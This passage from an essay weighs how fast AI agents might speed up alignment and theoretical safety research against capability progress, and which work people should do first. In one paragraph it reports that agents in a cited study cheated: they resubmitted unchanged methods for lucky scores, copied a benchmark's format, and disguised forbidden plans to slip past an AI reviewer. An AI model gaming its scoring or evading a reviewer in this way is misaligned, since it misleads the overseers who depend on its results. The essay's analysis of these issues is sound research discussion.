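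The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases. In five cases, their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points, but the study's check on general ability was too imprecise to establish that these drops were real losses.

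Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while a person cost $150 an hour. The agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Still, giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so they may not have needed that kind of guidance.

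Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the Opus model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt needed only about 2,400 training examples.

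Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In others, they copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

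### Why success with a score may not carry over

Both experiments relied heavily on the score. An agent that tries 150 methods doesn't need to know beforehand which is good, because it can pick the one that scores highest. Without the score, it would have no reliable way to choose. The score also made some of the cheating easy to recognise, because the researchers knew what a legitimate solution should look like. On a fuzzy task, a method that exploits the judge's mistakes may look like the best one.

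METR's November tests included fuzzier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result matters for the mathematician's tests for deception, because someone has to design those tests. Scoring philosophical arguments is closer to choosing between accounts of counterlogicals.

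Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste, since agents could find by brute force what a researcher with good taste would have tried first. It also hopes that researchers could use better weak-to-strong methods to train AI to judge fuzzier work. Both ideas depend on people being able to recognise a good result, and Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck.

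Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks hard fuzzy tasks may not matter so much. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that his team worked on them for much of 2025 but made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so their methods have little to improve.

But Leike points out that researchers have made progress measurable in several areas, including weak-to-strong supervision, audits of finished models and attempts to get past safeguards. In other areas, they could write a marking scheme, let AI optimise for it, and rewrite the scheme whenever AI found a way to cheat. He also says that decisions based on taste take very little of his team's time, so automating the engineering would help enormously even if people kept making those decisions. He thinks people only need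 to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves.

A reader objected that fuzzy judgements aren't confined to a few big decisions. An agent writing code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention. Nobody can check all of these choices.

Leike's remark about time describes a team that mostly runs experiments, but in the theory of agents example, finding the question and the definitions takes 35 of the 60 months. If those steps still went at human speed, speeding up the rest could make the whole project at most 1.7 times as fast.

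### Whether capabilities speed up at least as much

A faster theory is only useful if it is ready before the AI that needs it. Suppose the theory would take T months at the old human pace and AI would take R months at its old pace to reach the point where the theory matters. If AI labour speeds up theory by a factor m and AI progress by a factor c, the theory is ready in time when

m / c > T / R

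If theory and AI speed up equally, a theory that would have been late is still late. With T at 60 months and R at 48, theory has to speed up at least 1.25 times as much as AI does to be on time.

OpenAI has published data that bear on c. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. It measured this by log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about 7.1 times as fast.

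This doesn't mean that AI progress is seven times as fast. Before 2026, OpenAI's models improved mainly through training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Pretraining had hardly improved for almost three years, so any return to its normal pace would look like a large acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

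The cause is also uncertain. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and then used computing power it already had. The measurement also relies on a small sample of text from OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it.

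METR's estimate for Anthropic, about double the earlier pace, is a better guide to c because it covers the later stages of training. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's may have doubled in late 2025 because it was later to adopt the same kind of training on a large scale. If so, less of the speed-up would be due to AI labour, and the speed-up might not continue to grow.

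Future growth in c also depends on compute. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress doubled although the growth of its training compute didn't speed up. This counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without faster growth in compute. But a shortage of compute could still limit AI progress to several times today's pace. Theory needs far fewer chips, so the shortage would slow it less.

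Capabilities research gets better feedback than alignment research. Developers can measure pretraining loss on every new model and use benchmarks to check whether later training has worked. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly because the harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Theorists can check their proofs in Lean but have no comparable tool for their definitions. Anthropic's doubling should therefore be compared with the speed-up of theoretical work as a whole, which nobody has measured, rather than with the tenfold speed-up in solving known mathematical problems.

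In the invented example, AI development takes 24 months at twice the old pace. The theory takes 45 months if AI speeds up only the proofs, 28 if it also speeds up the definitions, and 22 if it speeds up the connection to real systems as well, so only the last version is ready in time. At 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, AI development takes 37 months and the 28-month version is also ready in time. At three times the old pace, the high end, it takes 16 months and all three versions are late.

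Developers could also change the comparison by slowing down. Pachocki proposes that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring AI. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but warns that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. A company could stay under a limit on loss while making its models much more capable in later training. If limits held AI to its old pace, AI development would take the full 48 months, and the theory would be ready in time even if AI sped up only the proofs.

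## Which work to do now and which to leave to AI researchers

If AI will soon speed up theoretical research, the mathematician could work on the tests and leave the theory for AI researchers. Whether that is wise depends on how useful an unfinished theory would be once those AI researchers are available.

### Nesov's argument for unfinished research

In April 2025 Vladimir Nesov argued on LessWrong that it could be worth a lot. His post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025), relies on four premises, of which he leaves the second mostly implicit:

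- People working alone can't finish some kinds of alignment research before powerful AI arrives.
- AI that can do alignment research, with or without human help, will arrive while there is still time to use its results.
- What this AI works on will depend partly on which research directions people have already described.
- The better people understand a direction, the better they can steer AI along it, and the better they can judge whether AI should pursue it at all.

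So even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be useful, because people can give it to an AI as a prompt and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, which might otherwise take decades to become practical. He contrasts it with interpretability and AI control (keeping people safe even from a misaligned AI), which could both plausibly be useful soon.

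Nesov's argument for slow research gives the theory some value even on short timelines, so it doesn't depend on late arrival being likely. The usual defence is that AI might arrive late. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% for short, medium and long timelines, the tests were worth 0.83 and the theory 0.6. The theory would match the tests if it delivered 0.29 on short timelines, about a tenth of its full benefit of 3.

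The post grew out of a comment Nesov made in an exchange with Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations. Demski thought the argument didn't suit research meant to change how people build AI in the critical period before they lose control of it. He said that for this purpose, a safer design that is almost ready and already has supporters is worth much more than ideas an AI could elaborate. Nesov replied that AI could quickly bring a rough idea much closer to being ready. He added that if only two years were left, even a design that people considered ready would need AI's help to replace the largest current models.

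### Whether AI would take up the work, and do it well

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. Time spent on deep theory also can't be spent on policy or the safety of current models. In the example above, a tenth of the theory's benefit is 0.3, which would make the theory worth 0.84, level with the tests. But a mathematician who was certain of short timelines would compare 0.3 with 1 and should choose the tests. Both the commenter and the author can therefore be right, since research can keep some value and still be worth less than something more urgent.

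Charbel-Raphaël also worried that a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov. It might be better to give AI researchers less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. In Anthropic's experiments, vague starting points helped the agents but complete human ideas didn't. In work on the theory of agents, AI would have no clear score to use in correcting a bad start.

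Another commenter, Kajus, pointed out that the idea depends on being able to trust the AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* warns that handing work over in a rush poses huge risks, although it is probably the best available strategy if people can't buy more time. If AI is honest but has poor judgement, Nesov's argument is stronger, because human guidance about what to study is worth more. If AI is secretly working against people, people can use only the results they can check. The mathematician's tests for deception would then help the theory too, by showing whether AI is fit to work on it.

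Even a trustworthy AI might never be assigned to theoretical alignment research. Nikola Jurkovic expected the leaders of AI companies to decide what their AI researchers do, and concluded that theorists should build their credibility and develop a widely accepted explanation of how their research would help. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a post from a writing programme run by Redwood, gives the example of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents should learn when none of their hypotheses is exactly right. Even if it were the best route to alignment, companies would be very unlikely to devote all their automated researchers to it. It would probably be easier to persuade them to pursue ARC's theoretical work.

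John Wentworth disagreed with Jurkovic. He argued that no company is far ahead of the others, so outside researchers can use a model close to the best on whatever they like, as long as one company sells access to it. Lucas Teixeira answered that once AI can automate research, companies will keep more of their computing power for themselves, and independent projects will fall behind. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models once these became too useful to hackers. If progress had sped up by then, a model only 90 days behind might be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

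Both sides can cite events from 2026. Liam Price solved an open problem with GPT-5.4 Pro, but OpenAI's ten August results came from a model it hadn't released. Theorists need little computing power, so a small share might be enough for them.

### What a head start is worth

Nesov's argument concerns the direction of later research. Work done now also leaves less for AI to do, but this benefit is often small.

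Suppose a project would take people ten years, and that AI able to do it ten times as fast arrives in two. If people start now, they finish two years of the work before the AI arrives. The AI does the remaining eight in 0.8 years, so the project ends after 2.8 years. If they wait for the AI, it does all ten years of work in one and the project ends after 3 years, so two years of human work bring the finish forward by about ten weeks.

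Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out a similar problem in 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone with a fixed budget can buy a computer today or wait for a faster one. Waiting pays for any calculation that would take today's computer longer than

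18 / ln 2 ≈ 26 months

The best plan for a calculation that would take 41.2 months if started now is to wait a year before buying a computer, which finishes the work about three months earlier. The mathematician's position is slightly different, because they can start now and switch to AI when it arrives. Starting now therefore never delays the theory, but it uses time that could have gone into the tests.

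Now suppose that two of the project's ten years are work that AI can't speed up, and that this work has to come first. If people do it now, AI can start on the other eight years of work as soon as it arrives, and the project again ends after 2.8 years. If they wait until AI arrives, the first part isn't finished until the end of the fourth year, and the project ends after 4.8 years. In this case, the same two years of human work save two years.

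In general, a year of work done before AI arrives saves 1/m years afterwards, where m is how many times faster AI will be at that kind of work.

| How fast AI will do the work | Time saved by a year of work now |
|---|---|
| No faster than people | 12 months |
| 3 times as fast | 4 months |
| 10 times as fast | 5 weeks |
| 100 times as fast | 4 days |

Researchers should first do the work that AI will speed up least. Suppose that in a year, AI will be able to work on the mathematician's 60-month theory, doing proofs 100 times as fast, and definitions and the connection to real systems three times as fast. If the mathematician does nothing until then, the theory will take 34 months from today. If the mathematician spends the year finding the question and starting on the definitions, it will take 23. Spending the year on proofs, even if that were possible before the definitions existed, would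 shorten the 34 months by less than four days.

The calculation assumes that AI researchers will do whatever people leave to them. *Which questions can't we punt*, a memo from Forethought about research on AI strategy, makes a similar assumption. It guesses that AI and wider human interest will increase the capacity for such research a hundredfold in about five years, though this could take from 1.5 to 15 years. It therefore concludes that researchers should, by default, postpone questions about superintelligence and concentrate on decisions people face before it arrives. The memo makes an exception for developing better concepts, because AI may be able to do research within an existing set of concepts before it can invent good new ones.

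A commenter on the memo replied that if there is a 50% chance that AI will later do over a hundred times as much work on a question, and otherwise nobody does much more, work on it now loses about half its value. With a 90% chance, it loses about nine tenths. If returns are logarithmic, a community should still give the question half as much effort in the first case, and a tenth as much in the second, as an equally important one that AI won't take over. The commenter concluded that the prospect of AI help should influence the choice of question but shouldn't rule any question out.

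Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten therefore fits someone who is about 90% sure that AI will make the work unnecessary. The commenter thought people could seldom be that sure, because outsiders might not have access to the AI, the answer might be needed early to give it time to spread, or AI might improve faster at engineering than at philosophy. One of the memo's writers thought 90% was often reasonable. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. After 2026, 90% looks reasonable for much of the routine work of proving precise statements, but hard to justify for choosing definitions.

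### What to do first

Posing problems should usually come before solving them. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts strong tools for design, such as the protein model AlphaFold, with subtler ones for generating questions. Good questions can also save more time than the table suggests. Suppose a year of work turns five years of vague inquiry into precise problems that AI can solve ten times as fast as people. That year of work saves four and a half years. A reply to the 2025 post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommends looking for problems that are difficult for AI to accelerate now but that a few years of hard work might make easy, and suggests ARC's theory as an example.

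Dividing a problem into short tasks also makes it easier to hand off to AI. AI can take over tasks that take a person a few hours well before it can take over those that take weeks, so *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* predicts that research that splits easily will speed up sooner.

Definitions deserve even more human time now. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal, acknowledges that theoretical AI safety is held back more by a shortage of good definitions and conjectures than of proofs. It recommends that people practise writing definitions and theorem statements in Lean without AI. Current models are only slightly unreliable at writing these, but later ones might be worse. Theorists can still ask AI to look for flaws in definitions they have written.

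Researchers need ways of checking results before AI starts producing them in large numbers. *Desiderata* describes a false sense of progress in interpretability after many new researchers took it up. A method might look impressive because it explained 40–60% of a model's behaviour on some measure, although what mattered might show up only at 99% or beyond. This could mislead people even if nobody cheated. AI could repeat the mistake on a much larger scale if it sped up experiments before anyone knew what to measure. In reply to Nesov, a commenter called Mis-Understandings said that people who expect AI help soon should prioritise finding a way to verify an approach, so that they can hand it to AI, and gathering evidence about whether it could ever work.

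How much to invest in training people depends on how their work combines with AI's. *Additive versus Multiplicative* compares two simple models. In the additive model, the total is the sum of human and AI research. If AI contributes 100 units and people raise their contribution from 1 to 1.5, the total rises by about half a percent. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI's research, so the total is the product of their understanding and AI's labour. Raising human understanding from 1 to 1.5 then raises the total by 50%.

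The multiplicative model probably describes current AI better. One reader of the post found language models useful only on topics they already almost understood, because the models usually gave convincing wrong answers before a correct one. Another reader doubted that expert supervision would be the bottleneck for long, and preferred to work on general methods of overseeing AI, which would help with everyone's problems. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a student who starts a PhD now will finish too late to supervise it. Experienced researchers can learn within months to direct AI agents, and Jurkovic expected companies to want people with that skill when AI was good at carrying out research but not yet at managing it.

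Some slow work involves very little thinking. The commenter avturchin compared alignment with research on ageing, which depends on following people for many years. AI can analyse the records quickly, but only if someone has collected them. In AI safety, building trust with a government or persuading a company to adopt a method may take nearly as long as it does now.

Engineering can often wait. If AI every year halves the time it takes to write research software, a project that needs eight months of an engineer's time today will need two months in two years. Jurkovic recommended delaying such projects, but noted that working software can also win over the people who decide what AI researchers do. Waiting makes sense only if the result will still be useful later. The mathematician's tests are for current models, so a delay of two years would defeat their purpose. But the mathematician can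 design them now and leave most of the coding to today's agents.

### Levine's problems for mathematicians

The mathematician Lionel Levine's collection of open problems shows how hard it can be to apply the rule. His survey led Claude and GPT to generate over 100 pages of problems. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians new to the field to try them. Contributors can submit solutions, corrections and new problems.

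One problem comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both betrayed. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and that a program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for the other. A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Levine asks how long a proof FairBot must be able to consider for two copies to cooperate.

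Another problem is how to find out what an agent believes. For example, an agent might have to choose between two medical treatments when a hidden factor determines which one works. By changing how likely the factor is and watching when the agent switches treatments, a researcher can calculate how effective the agent believes each treatment to be. Richens and Everitt proved that repeating this procedure can recover the agent's picture of cause and effect, provided that the agent chooses nearly optimally and the researcher knows its goal. Their method needs unlimited exact answers from the agent. Levine asks how many experiments are enough when each one reveals a single action.

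Both problems are already precisely defined, so under the rule a mathematician shouldn't spend 2027 solving them by hand. Duclaux and colleagues, whom Levine cites, have formalized the theory behind FairBot in Lean and built a system that writes proofs that pairs of programs will cooperate.

The slow work is deciding what the answers would mean. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't show whether the agent's picture of the world exists anywhere inside the agent. If the agent's goal is also unknown, we can't separate its goal from its beliefs by observing its behaviour without further assumptions, and someone has to decide which assumptions are reasonable for a language model. Levine also gives two competing accounts of an agent. In one, the agent maximises a numerical measure of success. In the other, its goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe, and it acts to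 make its observations fit that distribution. AI could prove theorems about either account, but choosing between them takes judgement about real AI systems.

Levine gives the example of an AI tool that is supposed to prove inequalities but returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. Levine traces this to a bad definition of the task. Defining the desired behaviour is the first of five stages in building an AI system, followed by measuring it, training, testing and deployment. More proofs wouldn't help until someone defines the task properly.

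However, the collection is also evidence against listing "posing problems" as human work, since AI models wrote much of it. They can evidently produce candidate problems quickly and, judging by what OpenAI's October results cost, could attempt all of them cheaply. The time of people who can tell which solutions matter would remain scarce.

Earlier attempts to recruit mathematicians this way are not encouraging. According to a participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, MIRI tried around 2012–2014 to divide alignment into appealing mathematical problems, and later mostly gave up on finishing its technical agenda in time. Another participant doubted that newcomers could feasibly be directed to the parts of the problem that matter. Working on one of Levine's problems might still be good training, even if AI could solve it faster, because a mathematician who understands the definitions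 can better supervise AI that uses them.

### When the rule fails

The rule depends on knowing what AI will be bad at, and recent predictions about that have not held up well. But a wrong prediction does less harm than it might seem to. If AI turns out to be ten times as fast as people at every part of the ten-year project, including the part it was expected to do slowly, the project still ends after 2.8 years, just as it would have if people had spent the first two years on any other part. The loss is whatever else they could have done in those two years.

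A more serious difficulty is that slow and fast work may be impossible to separate. Researchers often discover that a definition is wrong when they try to prove something with it, or when an experiment gives a result that makes no sense. If they put off all the proofs and engineering, progress on definitions may stall too. Theorists can avoid some of this by using existing AI, which is already good enough at proofs to test many definitions.

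The rule can also fail because of timing. It leaves eight years of work to be done in the 0.8 years after AI researchers arrive. If superintelligence arrives six months after them, the project will finish too late, even though people did the slow part first. *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats lack of time as an extremely serious way for automated alignment research to fail, even if the AI is safe and capable enough to do it. It also warns that people may not invest enough computing power, money and staff. It regards restraint in making AI more capable as extremely important for this reason.

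If AI researchers arrive very late, it is a mistake to keep waiting for them. Suppose they arrive after 15 years. If people do the slow part of the project in the first two years and then stop, the project will be finished after 15.8 years, whereas they could have finished it themselves in ten.
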